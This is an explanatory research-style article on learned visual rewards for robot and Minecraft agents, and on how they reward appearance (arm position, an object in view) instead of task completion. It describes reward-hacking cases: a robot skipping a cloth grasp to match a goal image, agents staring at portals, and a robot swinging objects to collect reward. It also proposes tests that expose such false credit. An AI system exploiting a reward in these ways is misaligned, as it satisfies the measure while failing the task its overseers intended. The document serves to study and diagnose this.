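# Learned visual rewards that follow appearance instead of task completion

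## How a reward is learned from video

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) describes a real robot arm that reached for a microwave door, missed the handle and pulled back anyway, with the door still shut. The learned function that scores the robot's camera images still gave the attempt a positive reward.

A visual reward is a function that turns camera images, plus a goal image or a written instruction, into a score for training or judging behaviour. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a robot tries a task many times and an algorithm adjusts the robot's control program, called its policy, towards behaviour that earned more reward. In a simulator, an engineer can write the reward by hand because the simulator provides measurements such as a door's angle, which a real kitchen does not.

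A reward that only records whether the robot succeeded at the end doesn't show which actions moved the task forward and which undid earlier work, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. It can also leave the robot with nothing to learn from. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) tried success-only rewards on simulated kitchen tasks, and the robot solved none of them. Giving the algorithm the true positions of the objects didn't help.

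The *task state* is the set of physical facts that decide whether the task is done, which in the microwave example is the angle of the door. A *cue* is any visible feature that the reward may respond to, such as the distance from gripper to handle. A cue is a *shortcut* if it accompanies completion in the training videos but can occur without it. Nearly everyone filmed taking hold of a microwave handle goes on to open the door, so a hand at the handle predicts an open door very well, but the prediction fails when a gripper slips. A *near-miss* is a failed attempt that shares most of the look and motion of a success, such as pulling after missing the handle. It is a *false positive* if the reward scores it like a success or does not remove the credit given before the failure.

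### What human video offers and what it lacks

Robot data is slow to collect because someone has to set up the scene, steer the arm through the task and reset everything afterwards. Verghese and Atkeson note that the resulting demonstrations often cover only part of the situations the robot will meet. Large amounts of video of people doing chores already exist. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Wu and colleagues, lists about 3,700 hours of daily activities in Ego4D and 100 hours of kitchen work in EPIC-KITCHENS, the two collections behind most of the human-video rewards described here. Both are egocentric, meaning the person doing the chore wears the camera.

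A reward is convenient to learn from such footage because it scores only the result, so the robot can find its own movements. Copying a hand's movements onto a gripper requires translating between two very different bodies, and small errors in the translation can ruin a grasp.

Footage from head-mounted cameras contains no robot commands and no record of force, so a firm grip and a loose one can look identical. The whole image also shifts whenever the wearer turns their head, so Verghese and Atkeson had to subtract the average motion of the background before measuring how objects moved. People also pause or leave one chore to start another, and the marked start and end of a clip can be wrong.

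The largest gap in these video collections is the lack of failures. They mostly show people succeeding at things they have done hundreds of times. Wang and colleagues list some exceptions, including 94.5 hours of cooking that includes botched procedures and 5.8 hours of assembly work with mistakes, but these are small next to Ego4D. A network trained only on successes has hardly any examples in which the hand reaches the door and the door stays shut, so little in its training makes it give the door more weight than the hand.

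### Three forms of reward

**Embedding distance to a goal image.** The user supplies a picture of the finished task, and the reward measures how far the current image is from it. The standard example is VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-training), the method of Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, trained on part of Ego4D. Its score is

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where o is the current camera image, g is the goal image, and φ is the neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers. The bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists. A perfect match scores zero and everything else scores below zero. At each step the robot receives the change in score,

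R = S(o_{t+1}; g) − S(o_t; g)

where o_t and o_{t+1} are the images before and after the step.

Suppose the distance to the goal image is 10 at the start, 6 with the gripper at the handle, and 0 with the door open. Reaching the handle then earns 4 points, and opening the door earns another 6. The intermediate distances cancel when the rewards are summed, so the total for a rollout (one recorded attempt) is the starting distance minus the final distance. An attempt that ends at distance 5 earns 5 points whether or not the door opened.

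The network φ is trained without any action data. Ma and colleagues start from the problem of learning a human demonstrator's policy from video. This can't be solved directly because the video doesn't record the actions, so they switch to the problem's mathematical dual, which doesn't contain them. The unknown in the dual is a value function, which predicts the total reward between the current frame and the goal. In this training problem, the reward is −1 for every frame that isn't the goal and 0 for the goal. A frame's value is therefore minus the number of frames left before the goal, with later frames counting slightly less.

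In practice, each training step cuts a random stretch out of a video and treats its last frame as g. The loss pulls the embedding of the first frame towards that of the last. It also penalises neighbouring frames whose distances to g don't fit together, and the fit it aims for is

d(o_t) = 1 + γ d(o_{t+1})

with d the distance to g and γ a discount factor a little below 1. If that held exactly, a frame with n frames left would sit at distance 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹, which is close to n when n is small. In words, training makes distance track the number of frames left. Doors and handles appear nowhere in the objective. And since the cut is random, the "goal" in training is often just some moment in the middle of a chore.

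VIP measures completion better than its training method might suggest. On 8 of 12 simulated kitchen tasks, its rewards correlated highly with hand-written rewards computed from the true task state, with R² reaching 0.95. A task counted if the correlation was high from any one of three camera angles, which somewhat overstates the method's success. Still, the network was trained on video of people's kitchens and had never seen this robot or its simulator.

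**Progress prediction** trains a network to estimate how much of a task is done from the current frame or from all the frames so far. The training target, called the progress label, is usually the frame number divided by the length of the video, t/T. *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) describes a simple version in which the network sees a single image and learns to output 0 for the first frame of a clip and 1 for the last. The network trains on a few hundred EPIC-KITCHENS clips per task and then scores videos of a robot gripper.

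Newer versions change what the model learns to predict. *Large Reward Models* (2026) sorts progress into eleven bins and also outputs a comparison between frames and a yes-or-no check for completion. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns to predict how far apart in time two frames are, and lists tasks with a lot of back-and-forth motion as a weakness. All of these labels can be taken from a successful video without extra annotation. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robometer* that the labels become ill-defined for failed attempts, where progress can rise and fall.

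A reward can also measure how well video matches a written instruction instead of a goal image. A second network turns the instruction into an embedding of the same length as the image's, and the score is the similarity between the two, usually the cosine of the angle between them. Ma, Liang and colleagues built such a reward in *LIV* by further training CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching pictures with captions, on 90,000 captioned segments from EPIC-KITCHENS. They combined VIP's objective with CLIP's, which pulls the last frame of each clip towards its own caption and pushes the last frames of other clips away from it.

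This training included no robots, but LIV's score often rose sensibly on robot videos. In one, a robot puts a hat on a bottle, and the score dips when the robot lifts the hat higher than necessary. One worry is that the caption-matching part of the training contrasts each clip mostly with clips of other chores. This trains LIV to distinguish an open microwave from a sliced onion, but much less to distinguish an open microwave from a shut one with a hand in front of it.

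### Deserved partial credit and false credit

It is reasonable for a reward to give partial credit for reaching the door handle. Reaching is a step towards opening the door, and the credit gives the robot something to learn from before its first success. A near-miss that scores above zero is therefore not enough to show that the reward follows appearance instead of task completion.

Credit is false if the score stays up after the grasp has missed, or if it reaches the level of a success. In the invented numbers above, the gripper correctly gets 4 points for reaching the handle. Once it has pulled back empty-handed, the robot is roughly where it began, so it should lose those points. If the score stays at 4, the robot still gets some reward for going through the motions, and if it climbs to 9 or 10, the robot gets about as much as it would for opening the door.

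Whether a robot should lose credit for an earlier step depends on the task, so someone has to write rules for it. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules for 1,117 videos of real robots. A placement that has to last loses its credit if the robot later knocks the object over, while an action that only had to happen once keeps its credit. They also kept a second reference score that adds up completed actions and never falls. The two scores ended at different values in more than a third of the executions, and the one that followed the task state fell at least once in more than half.

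One measure of false credit is the share of failed attempts whose final score reaches the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. It catches a near-miss that scores 10 but not an attempt that still scores 4 after losing progress, so a separate test checks whether scores fall when the task state gets worse.

How much a kept score of 4 matters depends on how the reward is used. Picking the best of twenty recorded attempts requires only the right order, so the leftover credit does no harm if successes score 10. It can do far more harm in reinforcement learning, which keeps pushing the policy towards whatever scores well, including situations where the scene's appearance doesn't match the task state.

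### Frame-order correlation

The most common check on a visual reward, frame-order correlation, can't detect any of this. Papers usually call it value-order correlation, or VOC, and it comes from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). The check scores every frame in a video of an expert doing the task, then computes the rank correlation between the scores and the frames' order in time. A result of 1 means that ranking the frames by score reproduces their order in time, and −1 means that it reverses that order.

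Before Value-Order Correlation (VOC), researchers judged rewards by eye, checking whether the reward curve rose smoothly on a few selected videos. VOC needs no labels beyond the order of the frames, so Ma, Hejna and colleagues could run it on 51 robot datasets covering more than 300 tasks.

VOC depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 give a VOC of 1, as do 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Using the frame number as the score also gives a VOC of 1. Completion and elapsed time rise together in a successful video, so any score that rises with time does well, whether or not it has anything to do with the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested a control "reward" that ignores the images and returns the elapsed time. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than that of every real reward they tested, but it scored zero at ranking final outcomes and at detecting setbacks in the task. RoboReward-4B,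 a reward trained on robot data, had a similar but smaller gap, with a VOC of 0.807 and a score of 0.072 out of a possible 1 for detecting setbacks.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues found that when they showed a vision-language model (a general model that takes in images and text) the frames of a video in order and asked for the percentage complete, it tended to return steadily rising numbers however well or badly the attempt went. Their method, GVL, shuffles the frames and keeps only the first in place as an anchor. This removes frame order as a cue, but leaves other cues that rise with time, such as a hand getting closer to the handle in every frame.

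A low VOC on clean successes therefore suggests that a reward is flawed, but a high VOC rules out few flaws. *EgoTSR++* (2026) likewise treats temporal order as a useful signal on successful demonstrations but not as a definition of progress, because real executions also contain failures, interruptions and actions that achieve nothing.

### The rewards in use in 2026

Visual rewards differ in their training data as well as in form. VIP and LIV were trained only on human video. Robometer was trained mainly on robot data, with about a million trajectories that span 21 robot platforms and include failed attempts, plus some human video. A prompted vision-language model needs no reward training. The user shows it the images and asks how far along the task is, as in GVL.

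The last two kinds dominate current testing. In their November 2026 study, Liang and colleagues compared 27 evaluators, most of them specialised robot reward models, along with general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They did not include VIP or LIV, though the accompanying survey catalogues both. VIP now seems to serve mostly as a baseline, as it did for Verghese and Atkeson. Several robot-trained rewards still use human video, and Verghese and Atkeson used it to build a new reward that predicts how the objects in a task should move.

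Because of these differences, a result about one kind of reward may not hold for another. VIP scores a single image against a goal. A gripper in front of a closed microwave can look the same just before a grasp and just after a missed one, and if the two images are identical, VIP must give them the same score. Robometer uses frames sampled from the whole attempt so far, so it could tell the two situations apart.

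In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) examined two rewards trained on robot data, ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine, along with GVL running on GPT-5. In one of their videos, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land beside the plate. The scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising after the spill.

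## Checking whether the reward follows the hand or gripper

If the reward rises during a video of someone opening a microwave, it could depend on the hand or on the door. Two small experiments can separate these effects. In one, the arm moves while the door stays shut, and in the other, the door opens with the arm out of the way.

For the arm, leave the door shut and run the robot through its usual reach, grasp and pull, shifted a few centimetres sideways so that the gripper closes on air beside the handle. For the door, park the arm where it normally starts, open the door by hand, step out of the picture and score the scene again. With S for the score, the two changes are

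A = S(arm moved, door shut) − S(arm parked, door shut)

O = S(arm parked, door open) − S(arm parked, door shut)

A needs two measurements, one at the highest score during the motion and one when the motion ends. It is also worth scoring the untouched scene about ten times beforehand, because camera noise and flickering light change the score slightly, and changes of that size are not meaningful.

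### Reading the two changes

Suppose the shut door with the arm parked scores −10 and a completed attempt scores 0. If A stays near 0 throughout and O is 9, the score depends on the door. The robot earns nothing for moving its arm alone, but it also gets no help finding the handle. This reward is adequate for a policy that already grasps the handle in half its attempts, but poor for one that starts from random movements.

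If A reaches 9 and O is near 0, the score depends on the arm. The robot can get nearly all the reward without touching the door, and reinforcement learning will probably train it to do so.

Many rewards will fall in between, for example with A peaking at 4 and O at 8. You can judge these by the end of the motion, when A should drop back towards 0 as the gripper pulls away empty. If A stays at 4, the credit is false.

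When both changes are small, the next step is to score one extra image, with the door open and the arm in the pose where it normally finishes. A high score means the reward responds to the arm and door only in combination, which can happen when the goal image shows the robot as well as the open door. In that case, the remedy to try is photographing the goal again without the robot and repeating the test. If the extra image also scores low, the reward probably doesn't work with this camera view or this goal.

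Rewards that use several frames, such as Robometer, need a video for each half of the test. Their training data contains almost nothing like a door opening with nobody near it, so a low O is weak evidence against them. A better test for these rewards is to film two attempts with nearly the same arm motion, one with the gripper on the handle and one with it just beside the handle, and compare the final scores.

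### Why a goal image can reward the arm

Roboticists encountered this problem before anyone trained rewards on large collections of human video. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that predict what the camera will see after each possible action and choose the action whose predicted image is closest, pixel by pixel, to a goal image. An arm covers far more pixels than a small object, so the planner often chose actions that put the arm where it was in the goal image and ignored the objects.

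Their remedy was to split the comparison in two:

C = λ‖r − r_g‖ + ‖w − w_g‖

Here C is the cost the planner minimizes, r is the robot's position, measured by its joint sensors, and w is the camera image with the robot's pixels removed. The subscript g marks the goal. λ sets how much the arm's position counts, and the user can set it to zero if the goal image contains no robot. Nobody chooses this weight in a reward learned from video, but comparing A with O gives a rough idea of how much the arm counts.

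Using an embedding doesn't by itself remove the problem. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) studied embeddings from networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. A network that reconstructs the whole scene has to encode the arm, so the arm's position affects the embedding distance to the goal. On five simulated tasks, the paper plotted this distance against the object's true distance from its goal, which is close to measuring O directly. Embeddings of the object alone tracked the true distance much better than embeddings of the full scene.

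The difference also affected the robot's behaviour in two tasks where it had to push a puck around a barrier. Some goal images showed the arm and the puck in different places. Policies trained with Skew-Fit, an earlier method that embeds the full scene, moved the arm to its position in the goal image but left the puck where it was, while those trained with the object-only reward moved the puck to its goal position. On door opening, the two methods performed about equally well.

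The arm often covers the object it is pushing, so removing the arm from the image can leave the object's image almost blank, and its distance to the goal then means little. ROLL adds a network with memory that infers the hidden puck's position from earlier frames. In a test that deleted 85% of the puck's pixels, this cut the average position error from 3.1 cm to about 1 cm. Occlusion can also spoil the arm test. If the gripper hides the handle, A mixes the effects of the arm's position and the missing handle. Choosing a camera view that keeps both visible avoids this.

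These experiments used networks trained on images of their own simulated scenes. They explain how a reward can come to depend mainly on the arm, but not how often this happens with rewards trained on human video.

Image editing can replace part of the test when robot time is short. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) altered frames of successful robot attempts to show an empty grasp or a gripper holding the wrong object. It also made harmless edits that should not change the score, such as a new background or a partly covered object. It used the edited frames to train and evaluate a robot-trained reward. Most of the evaluation reports frame-order correlation, so it doesn't give values for A and O, but anyone with the reward and the edited frames could compute them.

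### The robot that stopped grasping the cloth

In one task, Verghese and Atkeson used VIP's reward to train a real robot to fold a square cloth into a triangle. The robot had to grasp one corner and lay it on the opposite corner. The goal image showed the folded cloth with the gripper still above the two stacked corners. In one training run, the robot learned to skip the grasp and move straight to the opposite corner, where it stopped with the cloth still unfolded.

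That pose matches the goal image in everything except the cloth. VIP rewards any reduction in embedding distance, and moving the arm seems to have reduced it enough. In the same experiments, after the robot missed the microwave handle, the value function it had learned from VIP's rewards (its estimate of how much reward was still to come) stayed at a moderate level instead of dropping.

Verghese and Atkeson's alternative, Motion Prediction Reward, rewards the robot when the object moves as it does in human videos. They collect clips of the task from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Existing vision models find the microwave in each clip and trace its outline, and a tracker follows a grid of 32 by 32 points through the video. A network then learns to predict each point's position in the next frame from the current and previous images, the points' current positions and the fraction of the clip that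 has elapsed.

After each robot attempt, the same software tracks points on the real microwave. Every point now has two arrows per frame, the predicted movement a and the observed movement b. The reward at time t compares their directions:

r_t = Σ max( (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), 0 )

The sum runs over the points on the object. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The maximum turns negative values into zero. If the network predicts a movement of 10 pixels to the left and the point moves 6 pixels left and 8 up, the cosine is 60/(10 × 10) = 0.6. Because the fraction divides by the arrows' lengths, a slow pull in the right direction gets the same reward per frame as a fast one. Verghese and Atkeson describe the final reward as between 0 and 1, so their code must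 also scale the sum.

With this reward, missing the handle earned nothing because the microwave never moved. In the arm test, A should be close to zero by design, as long as the tracker doesn't mistake points on the gripper for points on the door. There is no such guarantee for O, because the network learned from clips that usually showed a hand manipulating something and could predict poorly when a door moves by itself.

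The formula gives zero reward for pushing the door the wrong way, the same as for leaving it alone, so a robot that swings the door back and forth can collect reward on every opening swing. VIP's changes in distance would cancel over such a cycle. Verghese and Atkeson saw something similar in testing. Finishing the task ended the attempt and stopped the reward, so the robot kept moving the objects without finishing. They fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward. Each extra step then lowers the total reward unless the motion is perfect, which favors finishing early.

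### How much the choice of reward changed

For the main comparison, Verghese and Atkeson had a person steer the robot's arm to record 10 demonstrations of each task, then trained a starting policy to copy them. Reinforcement learning then added corrections to that policy during 100 attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half. They did this three times for each reward on each task and tested each run's final policy 20 times.

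| Success rate | Open microwave | Fold cloth | Wipe counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion Prediction Reward | 76.7 ± 20.8% | 73.3 ± 7.6% | 56.7 ± 12.6% |
| VIP | 23.3 ± 32.1% | 8.3 ± 14.4% | 21.7 ± 10.4% |
| Starting policy | 45% | 45% | 40% |

Training on VIP's reward left the robot worse than before. Results varied widely between runs, but each run had 20 tests, so success rates move in steps of 5 points and the individual results can be worked out. If the ± figures are ordinary sample standard deviations, the three VIP runs ended at 60, 10 and 0% on the microwave and at 25, 0 and 0% on the cloth. By the same calculation, all nine runs with the motion reward finished above the starting policy, and eight of the nine VIP runs finished below it. The starting figures are also rough, since 45% means 9 successes in 20 attempts.

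So the gap between the two rewards is probably real, but its cause is less certain. The motion reward uses a separate network for each task, and someone tells the software which object to look for. VIP is one general network that receives only a goal image, as Verghese and Atkeson acknowledge. Its goal image for the cloth also included the gripper, and a photograph of the folded cloth alone might have given a better result. Verghese and Atkeson saw the skipped grasp in one run. They suggest that false credit for failed attempts is the likely reason VIP runs improved for a while and then got worse, but they did not test that explanation separately.

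In another experiment, Verghese and Atkeson came closer to testing whether the reward follows the hand or gripper. They removed the object outlines, so the network predicted and compared the motion of every point in the scene. The reward became noisier and the simulated robot learned more slowly. But removing the outlines also removed their correction for camera motion, so the result can't be attributed to the hand alone.

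VIP did better in simulation, where training ran for 300,000 steps, compared with roughly 15,000 on the real robot. In simulation, it matched the motion reward at opening a cabinet but did worse on the microwave. Verghese and Atkeson think that more data lets the policy learn the task despite the false credit. A reward with a large A may therefore be tolerable in a long simulator run but still keep a robot from learning in an hour of practice on hardware.

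### Painting out the hand

One obvious way to stop the hand from causing trouble is to erase it from the video. In *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, Chang, Prakash and Gupta tried this in 2023 with progress predictors trained on EPIC-KITCHENS clips of people opening drawers (348 clips), cupboards (419) and fridges (261). For testing, a person wearing a head-mounted camera recorded 25 videos of opening the same kinds of furniture with a reacher-grabber, the claw on a stick that people use to pick up litter, instead of a hand.

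The comparison used three kinds of input. The first was the raw image. In the second, an image generator painted over the hand or gripper, copying the background from earlier frames where possible. The third was the painted image with a green dot at the highest point of the erased hand or gripper, which showed its rough position but not its appearance.

The frame-order correlation was 0.558 with raw images, 0.605 with the hand painted out and 0.614 with the dot. Most of the gain came from drawers and cupboards. On fridges, the correlations were 0.660, 0.671 and 0.676. With so few videos, the increase from 0.605 to 0.614 could easily be due to chance.

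At most, this experiment can show that removing the difference between hand and claw helps a predictor transfer from people to a tool. The higher correlation doesn't show that Chang and colleagues' predictor responds to an open drawer, because a dot moving steadily towards the handle would also raise the correlation.

Their second experiment tests completion more directly. A Stretch robot learned how far to extend its arm before closing the gripper on a drawer handle and pulling back. The reward was the predicted progress at the moment of the grasp plus the predicted progress after the pull. Each round had 20 attempts, and the next round sampled new distances around those of the best seven. The robot succeeded more often with the painted image and dot than with either of the other inputs. But the action was a single number, so the robot had little opportunity to find a way to score well with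 the drawer shut.

Chang and colleagues conclude that painting out the hand throws away useful information about where it is relative to the objects. Rewards written by hand make the same point. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) notes that an object's progress can stay unchanged both when a robot is approaching it purposefully and when it is hesitating. A score based only on the object can't tell the two apart. One of the rewards in that work, which a simulator computes from true positions, is

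r = 0.8p + 0.2c

where p is the object's progress from 0 to 1 and c approaches 1 as the gripper nears the object. A robot that hovers over an object without moving it can earn at most 0.2, while completion is worth at least 0.8. The hand's position is both a useful guide and a shortcut, and this formula keeps the guide while capping what the shortcut can pay. When A and O are both large in a learned reward, their ratio shows whether it has anything like that cap.

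### Masks and substitute arms

Since 2023, several groups have hidden or replaced the hand in human video, mostly to train policies rather than rewards. *Phantom* (2025) blacks out the hand and draws a robot over it in the same pose. *Masquerade* (2025) paints the person out before adding the robot. It prepared 675,000 frames this way, and its tests showed that the drawn robot was essential. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes the EgoMimic method as masking the human arm during training and the robot's arm in the live camera image.

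These methods make a person look more like a robot, or make both look like a blank shape. *Shadow* (2025) found that replacing a robot arm with its plain silhouette made little difference to task success. Success rates on three real-robot tasks were 92, 70 and 98% with normal images and 92, 76 and 100% with silhouettes. *Cloak* (2026) also randomly distorts the outline of the mask over the gripper, so that a policy can't rely on the gripper's exact shape.

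Masking the arm leaves a silhouette that still shows where the arm is. Masking can therefore help a reward transfer from human hands to grippers without removing the shortcut, because a black shape beside the handle can raise the score just as a hand can. The arm test is worth running again after masks are added to a reward.

Erasing the arm from existing recordings and scoring them again may take less work than that test, but the editing can damage the evidence. *DexStitch* (2026) warns that painting over the arm changes the part of the image where the hand and object touched, so it copies the object's pixels back from the original frame. Those pixels show whether a gripper is holding a handle or sitting beside it, so a photograph taken with the arm actually parked is safer.

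Another approach leaves the hand out of the calculation. *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024) tracks points on the object in one human video and in the robot's attempt, and penalises the difference between the two movements. Unlike the cosine in Verghese and Atkeson's reward, this comparison depends on how far the object moves as well as in which direction.

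### Moderate scores for being close

Newer rewards trained on robot data have the same flaw, usually in a milder form. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes a short explanation at each step of a robot video and then gives a progress score. They used this score as the only reward for robots learning 40 tasks that were new to the model, starting from random movements. The robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of the tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 provided the reward.

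To see what went wrong in the rest, they reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and gave each failure one main cause. For SOLE-R1, 15% of failures came from relying on appearance that fits the goal, such as a gripper near a handle it hasn't pulled or an object lined up with a container but not released. These cases usually got moderate scores rather than 100. The figures for the general models were similar, at 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21% for Gemini Robotics-ER. With only 100 rollouts, the differences between the models mean little.

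Reporting a success that the images contradicted accounted for 35 to 42% of the general models' failures, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's. Schroeder and colleagues include in this group cases where a model mistook being close to an object for grasping it, so the 18 to 21% figure understates how often the gripper's position misled the general models.

SOLE-R1 gives credit for closeness partly because of its training labels. For simulated videos, Schroeder and colleagues computed progress from a weighted sum of two distances, from gripper to object and from object to goal. A robot that reaches the handle has made progress by that definition, so a moderate score matches the label.

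How the score is converted into reward also matters. VIP's reward is the change in score, so a robot that hovers beside a handle gets a reward once, when it arrives. SOLE-R1's reward is the score itself, scaled and clipped, so a robot that hovers at a progress score of 40 gets the reward for 40 at every step until the attempt ends.

Schroeder and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. On many of the tasks that SOLE-R1's robots failed to learn, the scores stayed low while the robot hovered near the object or repeatedly tapped the handle. The low scores were correct because the task was unfinished, but they gave the robot no information about which of those attempts came closest.

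## Checking for camera motion, visible objects and familiar scenes

The arm test also works for other cues. We change the cue, keep the task state fixed and measure how much the score changes. We again compare that change with O, the rise in score from opening the door. A cue that changes the score by 1 matters little if O is 9 but a lot if O is 2.

### An object in view

A reward may rise just because the microwave has come into view. To test for this, we can score the scene with the shut microwave out of view and then in plain sight. The difference is how much reward comes from seeing the microwave. We can then hold the second view for as long as a normal attempt lasts and add up the reward, which gives the total a robot can collect by looking at the microwave and doing nothing.

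The best-documented case comes from the video game Minecraft. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, trained a network called MineCLIP on about 640,000 short clips of Minecraft play from YouTube, each paired with the narrator's words at that moment. MineCLIP measures how well the last 16 frames of the game match a written goal. Their direct reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

MineCLIP receives the goal, such as "shear a sheep", along with descriptions of other tasks, such as "milk a cow". N is the number of descriptions, and P is the probability MineCLIP gives to the goal. Guessing would give 1/N, so the formula rewards only the amount by which P exceeds 1/N.

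The agent (the program playing the game) receives this reward at every step. With four descriptions and P at 0.85, the reward is 0.6 per step, so an agent that finds a good view and stands still for 200 steps collects 120. Fan and colleagues saw this problem in tasks with objects that don't move, such as finding a nether portal (a kind of doorway in the game), where an agent could learn to stare at the object without going any closer.

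Their remedy was to pay for the change in probability:

r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

If P starts at 0.25, the same agent receives a reward of 0.6 once, when the portal comes into view, and nothing for the next 200 steps. The agent is no longer rewarded for staring at the portal, but it is still rewarded for bringing it into view. It has a reason to approach only if P keeps rising as it gets closer.

Fan and colleagues report that the change-based reward worked better for static objects. However, their table comparing the formulas covers only animals, where this reward did far worse. Success at milking a cow fell from 64.5% to 7.6%, and at hunting one from 83.5% to zero. They don't explain the drop. Animals wander in and out of view, so P probably rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with what the agent does, and a reward based on changes in P includes those fluctuations.

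A second version of MineCLIP averages the 16 frames, so it ignores their order. Its reward can depend on what is in view but not on whether the agent is getting closer. Agents trained with it found the portal in 89.8% of attempts, compared with 37.4% for the order-sensitive version, but they never successfully hunted a cow. The order-sensitive version's portal success rate varied greatly between runs, so the portal comparison is weak evidence. The cow result is clearer, and it fits a reward that depends mostly on whether a cow is in view.

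Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, later gave an agent a shovel, the instruction "dig a hole" and MineCLIP's reward. The agent tended to dig out one block, then stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. Jiang and Lu consider this a reasonable way to follow the instruction, and I agree, since removing one block does make a hole. The instruction gives no depth, so whether the agent's continuing reward is false credit depends on how deep the hole was meant to be. Someone who wants a hole deep enough to hide in should define that as the task state before testing the reward.

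The case also casts some doubt on the 91.6% success rate that Fan and colleagues reported earlier for digging a hole. The game has no built-in check for that task, so they counted an attempt as a success if MineCLIP scored it highly enough. In their tests, this method agreed almost perfectly with people's labels for 100 successes and 100 failures. But training on MineCLIP's reward pushes agents towards whatever views MineCLIP scores highly, which may look nothing like the failures in that test set.

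### Apparent size as a measure of progress

An object looks bigger as the camera approaches it, so its share of the image is a rough measure of closeness. Jiang and Lu built a reward on this. They adapted MineCLIP to estimate which patches of the image show the target, then marked those patches 1 and the rest 0. Their reward is

r = mean(m × k)

where m is the map of ones and zeros, and k is a set of weights that are highest at the centre of the image and fall off towards the edges. A cow earns the agent more if it fills more of the view or sits closer to the middle. The weights matter when there are several cows, since the agent could otherwise score well by keeping two in view and approaching neither. In a test with two target cows, removing the weights cut hunting success from 67% to 14.5%.

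This reward followed distance more closely than MineCLIP's did. Across four kinds of animal, its rank correlation with the true distance ranged from −0.70 to −0.84, compared with −0.37 to −0.59 for MineCLIP.

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, had found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is anywhere in the frame. They built size into the training. Their network, CLIP4MC, learns from matching pairs of clip and text as MineCLIP does, but training sometimes treats a correct pair as a mismatch if the object looks small. The probability of that is

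p = 0.5 × max(1 − s/0.02, 0)

where s is the object's share of the image. A pair whose object covers 1% of the image has a 25% chance of this treatment, and one whose object covers 2% or more has none. CLIP4MC therefore learns to give distant objects lower scores.

The 2024 rows below come from Jiang and Lu, and the 2023 rows from Jiang and colleagues. Both groups trained agents to hunt animals that run away when hit.

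| Hunting success | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP, 2024 test | 3.8% | 5.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Size and position, 2024 test | 71.3% | 68.8% | 58.3% | 29.5% |
| MineCLIP, 2023 test | 11.6% | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| CLIP4MC, 2023 test | 39.8% | 45.9% | 30.6% | 26.1% |

The gains are large and appear in two separate sets of experiments, although the two research groups share members. MineCLIP does not always fail at hunting, since Fan and colleagues had earlier reached 83.5% on cows with it. Unlike the later groups' agents, theirs also repeatedly imitated its own best attempts. A reward that favors staring may therefore be usable with one training method and nearly useless with another.

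Size helps when the hard part is getting close to the target. Spiders and zombies come to the player, and CLIP4MC's lead over the official MineCLIP was smaller on those tasks, at 85.8% against 82.7% for spiders and 70.4% against 57.4% for zombies. Both scored about 84% on milking a cow. Size didn't help with chopping a tree either. Jiang and Lu think the hard part there is sustaining the attack for about six steps in a row, which rewarding closeness doesn't train.

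Jiang and colleagues conclude that size can't measure progress in "dig a hole" because the hole has no size until the agent digs it. But Jiang and Lu got an agent to keep digging deeper by naming the hole as the target. The two findings are compatible if the size reward only becomes useful after the first block is gone. From inside the hole, its walls presumably fill the agent's view.

When a robot operates a microwave, the microwave's size in the image is little help in judging whether the door is open. With a fixed camera, the microwave stays the same size throughout the attempt. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it looks larger as the gripper approaches, so its size is just another measure of where the arm is. The door can fill the view whether it is open or shut.

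### When seeing the object is part of the task

Credit for seeing an object is sometimes deserved. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to find a clock and pick it up. A language model broke the task into steps, and Amazon's Nova Pro, a general vision-language model, estimated progress from the robot's last two observations. The smoothed estimate jumped when the clock came into view, when the robot stood in front of it, and when the robot picked it up.

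Seeing the clock was real progress in the search, even though the clock hadn't moved, because the robot hadn't located it before and could now head straight for it. The same set of tasks includes one in which the object is already in view and the robot only has to pick it up. In that task, the same jump in reward for the same image would not reflect any progress. So whether the credit is false depends on whether the task includes finding the object.

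Another useful check in a search task is to turn the robot away after it has seen the clock. Yong and colleagues reward progress only when it passes its previous maximum, so the robot can't gain more by looking back and forth, but it also keeps the reward it already has when it turns away. That is fair if the robot remembers where the clock was.

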